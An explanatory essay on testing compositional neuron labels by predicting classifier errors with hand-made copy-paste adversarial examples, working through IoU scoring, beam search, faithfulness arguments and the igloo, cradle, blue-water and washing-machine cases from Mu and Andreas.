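# Testing explanations of neurons by predicting a model's errors: copy-paste adversarial examples and what they prove

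## How a neuron gets a concept label

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small units that each produce a number called an activation. A concept label describes, in everyday terms, the inputs that raise a neuron's activation. It can be a single word such as "water" or a logical formula such as "water or river, and not blue". Researchers label neurons to find out what a network has learned from its training data and where it is likely to make mistakes.

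A direct way to test such a label is to use it to predict the network's mistakes. If a neuron fires for water that is not blue, and its firing makes the network more likely to give a particular answer, then a person who knows the label should be able to edit a photograph and name in advance the mistake the network will make. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried this on an image classifier and a sentence-pair classifier. They called the edited inputs copy-paste adversarial examples because a person makes them by hand, inserting or changing an image region or a few words.

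Both networks were modest for 2020 and are now outdated, but the labelling method is still in use. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) builds on it, though it too uses older image networks and leaves Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, for future work.

### Two networks and their last layers

The image classifier was a ResNet-18 that had learned scene recognition from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into categories such as kitchen and coast. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network: its layers pass small filters across the image, so a neuron has a whole grid of activations, one for each image position. Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. After that layer the network does very little. It averages each neuron's grid into one number $a_n$ and computes a score for every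 class $c$ as a weighted sum:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_n w_{n,c}\, a_n$$

Here $b_c$ is a constant and $w_{n,c}$ is the class weight from neuron $n$ to class $c$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. When a neuron fires, it raises the score for "kitchen" if its class weight for "kitchen" is positive and lowers the score if the weight is negative. The effect of neurons in earlier layers is harder to interpret, because later layers transform their activations further.

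The second task is natural language inference, in which the network reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three relations between them. If the premise is "A girl is riding a horse on the beach", the hypothesis "A girl is outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The girl is indoors" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The girl owns the horse" could be true or false (neutral). Mu and Andreas used a BiLSTM, which reads each sentence word by word in both directions and condenses it into a vector of 512 numbers. The network joins the two vectors with their product and their difference, feeds the resulting 2,048 numbers through two layers of 1,024 neurons each, and computes a score for each class. It was trained on SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs. The concept labels describe neurons in the second of the two layers, where each neuron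 has a single activation per sentence pair.

One of those neurons, Unit 99, fires when the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. Its class weights are 0.043 for entailment, −0.029 for neutral and −0.021 for contradiction, so shared wording pushes the network towards entailment whether or not the hypothesis follows from the premise.

### From activations to an on/off mask

Mu and Andreas took the first half of their procedure from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). The method needs a probing dataset, which is a set of inputs already marked to show where each concept is present. For images, they used Broden, which merges several collections of segmented photographs. A pixel in Broden can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts from Broden's scene photographs, covering scenes,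 objects, parts and colours.

Next, the method runs the network over the whole probing dataset and records the neuron's activation at every position. It sets a threshold $T_n$ for each neuron $n$ so that the activation exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions. The activation grid is much coarser than the image, so the method interpolates it to the image's size. It then marks each pixel 1 where the activation is above $T_n$ and 0 elsewhere, producing a mask that can be laid over the annotations.

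Mu and Andreas adapted the procedure for sentence pairs, using SNLI's validation set of 10,000 pairs as the probing dataset. Each of the 2,000 most common words gave two concepts, one for whether it occurs in the premise and one for whether it occurs in the hypothesis. Each part of speech also gave two such concepts, and four further concepts recorded how much vocabulary the two sentences share. Here they counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was above zero. Many neurons in this network hardly ever fire, and they excluded any that fired on fewer than 500 pairs.

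Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely the neuron's mask matches a concept's mask. It is the number of positions where both are on, divided by the number where at least one is on, counted over the whole dataset rather than image by image. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). Plain accuracy wouldn't work because an image neuron is off at 99.5% of positions, so a label that applied to nothing would be 99.5% accurate.

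*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy example to show why two other obvious measures also fail. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires for the first three. The right label is "pet". But "animal" scores as high as "pet" on recall (the share of firing pictures that contain the concept), and "dog" scores as high as "pet" on precision (the share of the concept's pictures on which the neuron fires). IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues also ran two sanity checks on 18 measures, testing whether the score changes when a concept has far too few or far too many annotations. IoU was one of five measures that passed both.

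Network Dissection gives each neuron only one concept, the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for that concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, and they say the exact value made little difference to how networks compared.

At least in AlexNet, an older image network, single neurons line up with human concepts much better than random mixtures of neurons do, which is a reason to label neurons individually. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer, so that each new "neuron" was a blend of all the old ones. The rotated layer carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

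### Building a formula

A single concept often describes a neuron poorly, so Mu and Andreas let a label combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

| Formula | Formula on | Both on | At least one on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 160 | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| water OR river | 200 | 85 | 215 | 0.40 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 80 | 130 | 0.62 |

Adding "river" brings in 40 new positions, and the neuron is on at 25 of them. Excluding "blue" removes 90 positions, and the neuron is on at only 5 of them. If the second addition had been "OR sky", with 300 new positions and the neuron on at only 5 of them, the IoU would have dropped to 0.18.

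Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU exactly when the concept's ratio of new hits to new misses is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.40, a new concept needs more than two hits for every five misses. At 0.06, where typical image neurons start, one hit for every sixteen misses is enough. A low-scoring formula with many ORs can therefore include concepts that the neuron ignores most of the time.

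There are too many possible formulas to try them all. By La Rosa and Gilpin's way of counting, 1,105 concepts and three connectives (OR, AND, AND NOT) give about 12 billion formulas of just three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, a standard shortcut. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of those ten with every other concept in every permitted way, scores the results, keeps the best ten again, and repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length, which was ten concepts for most of the image work. For the sentence network, they added an operator that stands for a word's five nearest neighbours in meaning, so one term can cover several related words.

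Beam search can miss the best formula because it can't recover a concept combination it discarded early. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to compute the best formula and compared it with the one beam search found. The two differed for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The loss in score was slight. Among the ResNet neurons where the formulas differed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formula.

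Formulas with nearly the same score can differ greatly in meaning, which matters to someone planning an edit. In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's cases, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Their IoU is identical because no image in the dataset combines a ball pit with a dining room. But if someone pastes a ball pit into a dining room, the first formula implies that the neuron stays off and the second that it turns on, and the dataset has no image that could test which is right.

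### How well the formulas fit

For the image network, the best single-concept labels had a mean IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised this by 68%, to 0.099, and the gains shrank beyond ten. Some increase was expected, because the search could still choose a single concept when adding more didn't help, so the finding is the size of the increase. For the sentence network, scores were still rising at thirty concepts.

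Adding concepts to the label for unit 106 made it fit the neuron better. Network Dissection labels the unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Using three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and using ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts and excludes football fields. The neuron responds to sports grounds, and "bullring" was the closest single-concept label. Longer labels also distinguish neurons from one another better. "Pool table" was the best one-concept label for 15 different neurons, but 97% of the three-concept labels were unique.

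In absolute terms the fit is still loose. If a neuron's mask and its formula cover equally large areas, an IoU of 0.099 means that about 18% of each lies inside the other. Part of the shortfall is probably geometric, since a coarse grid stretched over a photograph cannot trace the outline of a tennis court. Mu and Andreas also mention noisy activations and concepts that nobody annotated. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the search chose each label to maximise the same IoU that is reported here. Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a label on data that was not used to choose it. This concern is greatest for rare concepts, and a scene category in Broden has 38 example images on average.

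A high score also does not guarantee an informative label. The sentence network's Unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, far above the image network's mean of 0.099. Its formula amounts to "the premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis does not contain *sleeping*, *alone* or *nobody*". Mu and Andreas list this neuron as unclear. Almost every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true of most pairs. A formula true of every pair would have an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron fires, which is already high for a neuron that fires on more than half of them.

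Mu and Andreas also read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen image neurons and judged whether each made sense. They found a meaningful combination in 69%. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that the neuron fires for at least some unrelated things, as with "bookcase OR fire station OR book". Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose words plainly belong together, such as kinds of tower. Another 10 picked out a special case of a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In the remaining 28, the words had no obvious link, but the images had a visible one. For example, the three things in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails. IoU cannot confirm that reading, which comes from the person looking at the pictures, because Broden has no annotation for vertical rails.

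### Fit, plausibility and faithfulness

A label should ideally be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model does internally. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model made the forecast. Such an explanation would do more harm than one that was obviously bad. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

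By that standard, the 69% measures plausibility. So does an earlier check by Bau and colleagues, who showed paid raters the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Oikarinen and colleagues point out another weakness, that such ratings measure only recall. For example, a rater who sees only pictures of dogs and cats has no reason to reject the label "animal".

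A formula's IoU doesn't depend on whether people find the formula convincing, but it measures only how much the neuron's activations and the concept overlap on the images in the probing dataset. A neuron that responds to ripples, for example, would score well for "water" if nearly everything rippled in the dataset were water, but it would also respond to a sheet of corrugated iron. A label that fits the dataset can therefore fail on new inputs, including edited ones. Mu and Andreas themselves warn that neuron labels cannot "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

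*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. A label for one neuron in the last layer can cover at most one such step. The label "water and not blue" may predict when the neuron fires without explaining how the earlier layers produce that firing or what the other 511 neurons contribute to the answer.

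Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so some input will always expose a gap between the two. For them, the useful question is how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

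Criteria for measuring how faithful an explanation is can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four input features and gives its answer a score of 20. Three explanations each name two features as the important ones. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the named features are kept, and a smaller loss is better. The loss is 19 for features 1 and 2, 13 for features 2 and 3, and 14 for features 3 and 4, so the second explanation ranks best. Comprehensiveness measures the loss when the named features are deleted, and a larger loss is better. Those losses are 14, 15 and 19, so the third explanation ranks best. Infidelity compares the importance values behind each explanation with the effect of removing one feature at a time, and the first explanation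 matches perfectly. The model is the same throughout and there is no measurement error, so the results differ because the criteria test different claims.

Shanklin and colleagues restrict their proof to explanations that rate or select input features, so it doesn't cover neuron labels, but labels have the same ambiguity. One test of the label "water and not blue" checks whether the neuron fires on the regions that match the formula. A stricter test checks whether turning the water blue switches the neuron off, and a third checks whether the model's answer changes when the neuron switches off. A label can pass the first two tests and fail the third, for instance because the neuron's class weights are all close to zero.

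## The copy-paste test and the argument behind it

The copy-paste test measures only the model's answer. If a neuron has almost no effect on that answer, an edit aimed at it will fail even if its label is good, so Mu and Andreas looked for candidates among the neurons with the largest class weights.

### From a label to an edit

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a class, such as the scene "clean room".
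2. Rank the last-layer neurons by their class weight for it.
3. Read the formulas of the top few neurons.
4. Pick a term that does not belong to the class. One of the main contributors to "clean room", for instance, also fires for igloos.
5. Edit an input so that the term becomes true or false. Pasting in an igloo should switch that neuron on. If a formula contains "NOT blue", adding blue should switch the neuron off.
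6. State the expected answer, then run the model on the edited input.

The fourth step takes the most judgement. Many of the top neurons have sensible labels. Houses and staircases contribute to "fire escape", and water and foliage to "swimming hole". An edit that adds a staircase and gets "fire escape" would reveal little, because staircases are part of a fire escape. The useful terms are those that do not belong to the class, and they appear in a formula for two reasons. Some name a spurious feature, which occurs with the class in the training data but does not make an input a member of it. Others appear because the neuron is polysemantic.

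Foreign terms are easy to find in the sentence network. A single word almost never determines whether one sentence follows from another, so Mu and Andreas regard most of the formulas they found there as "spurious by definition".

The sixth step is an ideal. Mu and Andreas call their edits predictable but do not describe writing down the expected answers beforehand. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes this and similar earlier work as proofs of concept that needed human interpretation and trial and error. Someone who tries ten edits and keeps the one that works has used the label as a source of ideas and has not really predicted anything. A conference reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper also complained that the section on edits had "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements".

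### What one neuron does to the scores

Unit 39 in the sentence network shows how much a single neuron can affect a prediction. Its formula is true when the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the premise contains no adverb, no "hair" and no "'s". The IoU is 0.465, which is high for this method. Mu and Andreas publish the unit's class weights but not its activations, so suppose that an edit raises its activation by 20.

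| Class | Class weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −0.117 | −2.34 |
| Neutral | −0.053 | −1.06 |
| Contradiction | +0.047 | +0.94 |

The softmax function makes the odds between two classes depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{p_{\text{contradiction}}}{p_{\text{entailment}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{contradiction}} - s_{\text{entailment}}}$$

The edit raises the contradiction score relative to the entailment score by $(0.047 + 0.117) \times 20 = 3.28$, which multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by $e^{3.28}$, or about 27. Relative to the neutral score, the contradiction score rises by only 2.0, which multiplies the odds by about 7. Unit 39 mainly lowers the entailment score.

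A factor of 27 may not be enough to change the model's answer. Suppose the model starts out giving entailment 90%, neutral 8% and contradiction 2%. After the edit the figures are 52%, 17% and 31%, and the model still answers entailment. The odds of entailment against contradiction started at 45 to 1, and the activation would have to rise by a little over 23 to make the two classes equally likely. Predicting the answer after an edit therefore requires the model's scores on the original input as well as the label and the weights.

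They also need some idea of how strongly the neuron will fire, which the formula doesn't provide. In the sentence network any activation above zero counts as "on", so a formula can be perfectly accurate without distinguishing an activation of 0.1 from one of 40. The assumed 20 is plausible because activations run from about 19 to 45 for the example pairs that Mu and Andreas print for other neurons. But those seem to be the pairs on which each neuron fires hardest, and an ordinary pair may well produce less.

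For images, the size of the pasted object also matters, because the network averages each neuron's activations over a grid of positions before it applies the class weights. ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid for an image of the usual size. If a pasted object raises the neuron's activation by 20 at ten of the 49 positions, the average rises by only about 4. A bigger object raises the average more, but it also covers more of the original scene.

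### Three kinds of prediction

The most specific prediction names the class that the model's answer will move to. Places365 has 365 scene categories, so if someone pastes an igloo into an image of a corridor and predicts "clean room", 363 other wrong answers would count against the prediction. These answers aren't all equally likely. Casper and colleagues note that copy-paste attacks are much easier between related classes, so correctly predicting a scene that looks like the original is less impressive than predicting one that doesn't.

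The same kind of prediction is a weaker test in the sentence network, which has only three classes. When the "nobody" edit turns an entailment into a neutral pair, the model can make only two mistakes, still predicting entailment or switching to contradiction. Someone who knew the model would err could pick one of the two at random and be right half the time.

A less specific prediction is that the answer will move away from a class. If a neuron supports "swimming hole" in response to water that isn't blue, then colouring the water blue should lower that class's score. We can't tell from the neuron's label which class will replace it. In Mu and Andreas's example the new answer was "grotto". Someone could perhaps have guessed that from the class that came second on the original picture, but the guess would rest on the model's scores, not the neuron's label. Almost any edit that damages the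 picture enough would also move the answer away from "swimming hole".

Finally, we can predict that the model's answer will stay the same even though the true label has changed. Unit 15 fires when the hypothesis contains "sitting" and pushes the network towards contradiction. If someone edits the premise so that the two sentences no longer conflict, but keeps "sitting" in the hypothesis, the model should still answer contradiction. Two of the four sentence examples in Mu and Andreas are of this kind. The resulting error is real, but this is the least specific of the three predictions. Small edits often don't change a classifier's answer, and a network that ignored the changed words for a different reason would make the same mistake. The edit also never switches the labelled neuron on or off, so it doesn't test the effect of doing so.

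### How copy-paste examples differ from other attacks

Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes too small for people to notice. An algorithm adjusts the pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise the score of a wrong class. Casper and colleagues point out that these changes look like noise even when exaggerated, so they reveal little except that the network is vulnerable to them. A copy-paste edit is visible, and a person can describe it in a few words.

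Unlike a change too small to see, a visible edit such as adding "nobody" to a sentence can change the right answer. Someone must therefore decide what the right answer to the edited input is before calling the model's answer an error.

Making the change visible isn't sufficient either. Algorithms can also compute conspicuous patches that fool a network wherever they appear in an image, and some resemble real objects. Casper and colleagues warn that such a patch may work because of a pattern people overlook, not because of the resemblance. An overlooked pattern is less likely to be the cause when the patch is part of an ordinary photograph.

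#### Word triggers

For text, the closest comparison is with words found by an algorithm. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences that push a model towards a chosen answer when placed in front of any input. Their algorithm starts with a filler word such as "the". It then uses the model's gradients, which measure how the error changes as the input changes, to estimate which replacement would most push the model towards the chosen answer across a batch of examples. It repeats this step until the sequence stops improving.

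Mu and Andreas group this work with "black-box" approaches, which is a little misleading because the search needs full access to a model's gradients, though the triggers it finds also work on models it had no access to. The search doesn't use any account of what the neurons represent.

On SNLI, the search found "nobody", which also appears in Unit 39's formula. Putting this word in front of the hypothesis made one model answer contradiction for 99.43% of entailment pairs. On a model not used in the search, it lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. So a person can find this mistake and measure it on thousands of sentences without labelling any neurons.

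Labels can still suggest edits that a trigger search would miss. Wallace and colleagues had much less success with contradiction pairs, where their best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. They suspect that the models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A trigger can't exploit this tendency because it is the same for every premise. Someone who has read the label of Unit 99, the neuron that fires when premise and hypothesis share most of their words, would know to rewrite the hypothesis using the premise's words.

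#### Patches chosen from pictures of features

The closest earlier work on images is *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019). They studied InceptionV1, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, using feature visualisation, which synthesises an image to show what a given pattern of activations responds to. They collected activations from a million photographs, grouped similar activations, averaged each group and made a picture of each average. The activation atlas is a map of these pictures. They also estimated which classes the activations behind each picture support, which is as straightforward in the last layer as it is in ResNet-18.

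To plan an attack, the researchers compared two similar classes and looked for anything odd in the pictures that distinguished them. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". Similarly, something resembling a steam locomotive helped change "snorkel" to "scuba diver", apparently because the network uses the same features for air tanks.

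Carter and colleagues measured how often this works. They tried ten patches of each type on 1,000 images of the original class, and the model's answer changed to the intended class in about 2 out of 5 images. When they chose the best corner and most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about half. They also tried a patch of random noise, to check that the real patches weren't working just by covering the original object. Mu and Andreas report no comparable rates.

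Mu and Andreas add a more explicit prediction. A person has to decide what a picture in an atlas depicts, and if the baseball had failed, they could have decided that the picture showed something else. A formula is fixed before anyone makes an edit, and it has a score against annotated data. It also describes one neuron, whereas each picture in the atlas represents many neurons firing together. However, a formula can contain only concepts that somebody has annotated, while people reading the atlas could use any concept.

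In 2021, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to CLIP, a much more general vision system. Its researchers identified a neuron that responds both to images of piggy banks and to the text "$$$". They did this using feature visualisations and the images that activated the neuron most, without logical formulas. By making the neuron fire, they got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Casper and colleagues later fully automated the search. Their program generates artificial patches that fool a network, then searches a large collection of ordinary images for those that produce similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. It found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy-paste attacks that they knew of from earlier papers. Copy-paste examples can therefore be found without anyone having a correct label for any neuron. Such an example supports a label only if someone used the label to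 predict it.

### The argument from prediction to faithfulness

Mu and Andreas claim in their abstract that the edits "change model behavior in predictable ways". They don't claim that this proves the labels faithful, but it's natural to read the edits as evidence of that sort, and another of the paper's reviewers described them as a test of causality. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

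1. The formula correctly describes when the neuron fires, on the edited input as well as on the probing dataset.
2. The edit changes the named concept and little else.
3. The change in the neuron's activation moves the class score.
4. The error would not have been expected if the explanation were false.

Therefore the explanation is faithful.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why the error should occur if the score moves far enough. By themselves, they don't justify inferring from the error that the label is right, because the model may have erred for another reason. Premise 4 is meant to address those other reasons.

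**Premise 1** rules out labels that match the neuron on the probing dataset but not on the edited input. Edits often create combinations that the dataset lacks, like the ball pit in the dining room. The premise also covers the less obvious parts of a formula. For example, Unit 39's label implies that adding "nobody" will not activate the neuron if the premise sentence contains an adverb. If the edit worked just as well on such a sentence, that would count against the label, even though the model had made the expected mistake.

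**Premise 2** excludes side effects. A pasted object hides whatever was behind it and adds its own edges, colours and background. The noise patches in the atlas experiment controlled for the hiding but not for these additions. Inserting a word can also have side effects. Adding "nobody" to a hypothesis lowers the share of words it has in common with the premise, which could switch off Unit 99 and so weaken entailment without involving Unit 39.

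**Premise 3** excludes cases where the neuron behaves as its label implies but the answer changes for some other reason. A last-layer neuron's own contribution to the score can be calculated with simple arithmetic. It remains unclear how large that contribution is compared with those of the other neurons that react to the same edit.

According to the published formulas, at least two other neurons should also respond to "nobody". Unit 70 should switch on when the hypothesis contains the word, unless the two sentences share most of their words, and its weights favour contradiction over entailment by 0.146. Unit 473 should switch off, and its weights favour entailment over contradiction by 0.070. If all three activations changed by 20, the gap between contradiction and entailment would move by 3.28 + 2.92 + 1.40 = 7.60, with Unit 39 contributing 43%. The calculation depends on the accuracy of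 the labels and the assumed activations, but it shows how an edit aimed at one neuron could succeed largely through others.

**Premise 4** excludes errors that would have happened anyway. It's easiest to state with probabilities. Let $F$ stand for "the explanation is faithful" and $E$ for "the predicted error occurs". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

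Suppose the error has an 80% chance of occurring if the explanation is faithful. Seeing the error doubles the odds in favour of the explanation if it would otherwise have a 40% chance of occurring, and multiplies them by 80 if it would otherwise have a 1% chance. This is why it matters whether we predict one specific class out of 365 or only that the model's answer will stay the same.

The denominator, $P(E \mid \text{not } F)$, depends on what else could have led someone to expect the error. For "nobody", an obvious candidate is a table of word counts, from which a person could have made the same kind of prediction. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by how strongly each is associated with a given answer in the data, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. They also took words straight from such a ranking, without any search, and found that adding "no", "tv"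 or "naked" to the hypothesis cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. If the model keeps its answer when the label implied it would change, the label may be wrong. But the edit may also have disturbed something else, or the neuron may have fired too weakly to change an answer the model was confident in. Telling these apart requires measuring the neuron's activation before and after the edit, because it can't be inferred from the model's answer.

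## Image cases: blue water, igloos and washing machines

Mu and Andreas published four image cases, each aimed at a different scene class. For each class, they listed the three last-layer neurons with the largest weights for that class, gave a three-concept formula for each neuron, and targeted one of the neurons. The classifications below come from the ResNet-18 whose neurons they had labelled.

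| Class | Formula of the targeted neuron | Class weight | Edit | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.38 | Turn the water blue | swimming hole | grotto |
| Clean room | martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain | 0.34 | Paste an igloo into a corridor | corridor | clean room |
| Fire escape | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | 0.26 | Paste a cradle into a street | street | fire escape |
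| Viaduct | washer OR laundromat OR viaduct | 0.36 | Paste laundry machines onto a forest path | forest path | viaduct |

In the blue-water case, the label predicts only that the model's answer will move away from "swimming hole", while in the other three cases it also predicts the new class.

Most of the eight formulas that Mu and Andreas did not use make sense. The two strongest contributors to "viaduct" fire for viaducts, aqueducts and similar structures, with weights of 0.48 and 0.46. The largest weight, 0.57, connects "fire escape" to a neuron for fire escapes, bridges and staircases. "Clean room" is the exception, and it offered many possible ways to fool the network. Its top neuron fires for pool tables, machines and bank vaults, and only the third neuron on its list has "clean room" in its formula, alongside batter's boxes and martial arts gyms.

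### Blue water

The swimming-hole edit is in one respect the cleanest of the four, because it changes only a colour. The trees and rocks stay visible, so the other two neurons on the "swimming hole" list, which fire for forests, waterfalls and creeks, should respond much as before.

But the edit depends on the weakest part of the formula, the "NOT blue" term, which adds about 0.01 to the IoU. Mu and Andreas show how the search built up the label for this neuron, Unit 483. "Water" alone has an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" has 0.15, and adding "NOT blue" raises it to 0.16. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same full formula has an IoU of 0.13.)

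It doesn't take much for an exclusion to raise the score. Let $I$ be the number of positions where the neuron and "water OR river" are both on, and $U$ the number where at least one is on. Suppose the neuron is on at $h$ of the blue-water positions and off at $m$ of them. Excluding blue removes the $h$ hits from the overlap, but those positions stay in the union because the neuron is still on there. The $m$ misses leave the union altogether. The score rises under this condition:

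$$\frac{I-h}{U-m} > \frac{I}{U} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{h}{m} < \frac{I}{U}$$

At an IoU of 0.15, excluding blue raises the score as long as the neuron is on at fewer than about 13% of the blue-water positions. A neuron labelled "NOT blue" can therefore still fire on blue water, only less often. The label doesn't guarantee that recolouring a swimming hole blue will switch the neuron off, and Mu and Andreas don't report its activation after the edit.

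Even if the neuron does switch off, its effect on the answer depends on a number they don't print. Let $a$ be the neuron's average activation before the edit and $w_{\text{grotto}}$ its weight for "grotto". Switching the neuron off changes the lead of "swimming hole" over "grotto" by

$$-(0.38 - w_{\text{grotto}})\,a$$

Grottoes often contain water, so the neuron may well support that class too. If $a$ is 2, the lead shrinks by 0.76 when the weight for "grotto" is zero, but by only 0.16 when the weight is 0.30. Predicting the replacement class would require the neuron's weights for all 365 classes and the scores on the original photograph.

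The recolouring may also have changed the answer by raising the score for "grotto", through neurons that respond to blue, because photographs of grottoes often show vividly blue water. The published result gives only the top answer before and after, so we can't tell whether the score for "grotto" rose or the score for the original answer fell.

Mu and Andreas also report that Unit 483 shares its label, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", with a second neuron, although almost all three-concept labels in the network are unique. If the label is right for both, blue water should switch both off. The second neuron's weight for "swimming hole" can't exceed 0.27, the lowest weight on that class's list, but that neuron could still account for part of the change.

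### Igloo, cradle and washing machines

Mu and Andreas describe the clean-room neuron as one that detects ice and igloos, but the word "igloo" doesn't appear in the printed formula. Of the three printed terms, only "ice" covers an igloo, so a person had to choose the igloo as an example of ice. By the same formula, adding a fountain or a piece of a martial arts gym to the corridor should also have pushed the answer towards "clean room". Mu and Andreas don't report trying either. A fountain would have made a good second test because it looks nothing like an igloo. If the igloo worked only because it is a large, smooth, white object, the fountain would probably have failed.

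The cradle case has a similar gap, because pasting in a cradle can't distinguish between two explanations of the neuron that both predict "fire escape". Elsewhere, Mu and Andreas label the neuron "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", with an IoU of 0.12, and interpret it as detecting vertical rails. (They number it 102 there and 104 here, which could confuse anyone repeating the experiment.) If the neuron detects rails, the cradle works because of its bars, and a section of fence should work equally well. If it responds to cradles as such, the fence should have no effect.

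The starting photograph also makes this prediction easier than it looks. Fire escapes are attached to buildings along streets, so a street scene probably already has some features of a fire-escape scene.

The washing machines are the most impressive case because it is hard to think of an ordinary reason to expect "viaduct". Someone who had never seen the neuron's label would probably expect the network to keep answering "forest path" or switch to "laundromat", which is also a Places365 category. The neuron may respond to rows of arches, and a row of round washer doors looks a little like one, although Mu and Andreas don't suggest this.

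The label still doesn't fully account for the answer. A neuron that fires for washers and laundromats very likely also has a positive weight for "laundromat", but Mu and Andreas report only its weight for "viaduct". The formula explains why the score for "viaduct" should rise when washing machines appear. Explaining why "viaduct" beat "laundromat" would also require the second weight and the contributions of the other neurons that respond to the machines. The igloo case has the same problem, because "igloo" is also one of the network's possible answers.

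### Size and position

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, asked how much the results depended on the size and position of the pasted object. Mu and Andreas responded by pasting the same three kinds of object at various sizes and positions. For each attempt, they recorded whether the model's answer changed to the intended class, changed to another class or stayed the same. They left out the blue-water case, which has no pasted object to resize or move.

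When the pasted object was too small, the model generally kept its original prediction. At larger sizes, the igloo changed "corridor" to "clean room" quite reliably, and the cradle changed "street" to "fire escape" less reliably. Some of the washing-machine pastes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct". Mu and Andreas show the outcomes as coloured images and give no totals.

Whether "aqueduct" counts as a success depends on how strictly someone reads the prediction. Aqueducts and viaducts both have rows of arches, and the two neurons that contribute most to "viaduct" have both words in their formulas. Mu and Andreas make the stricter choice and mark "aqueduct" as a different class. This choice could change the success rate for this case a good deal, so an experimenter should make it before running the model.

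The size effect is what we would expect, because the network averages each neuron's activation over the 49 positions of its 7 by 7 grid. If a pasted object raises the activation by $r$ at $k$ of those positions, the score of a class with weight $w$ rises by

$$\Delta s = w \cdot \frac{k\,r}{49}$$

Suppose the igloo raises the activation by 10 wherever it appears. If it covers a 3 by 3 block, the average rises by $90/49 = 1.84$. If it covers a 2 by 2 block, the average rises by $40/49 = 0.82$. With a class weight of 0.34, the score for "clean room" goes up by 0.62 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. If "corridor" was ahead by 0.5 and its own score doesn't change, the larger igloo changes the answer and the smaller one doesn't. (In a real network the effect is less tidy, because each grid position also receives information from well outside its own patch of the image.)

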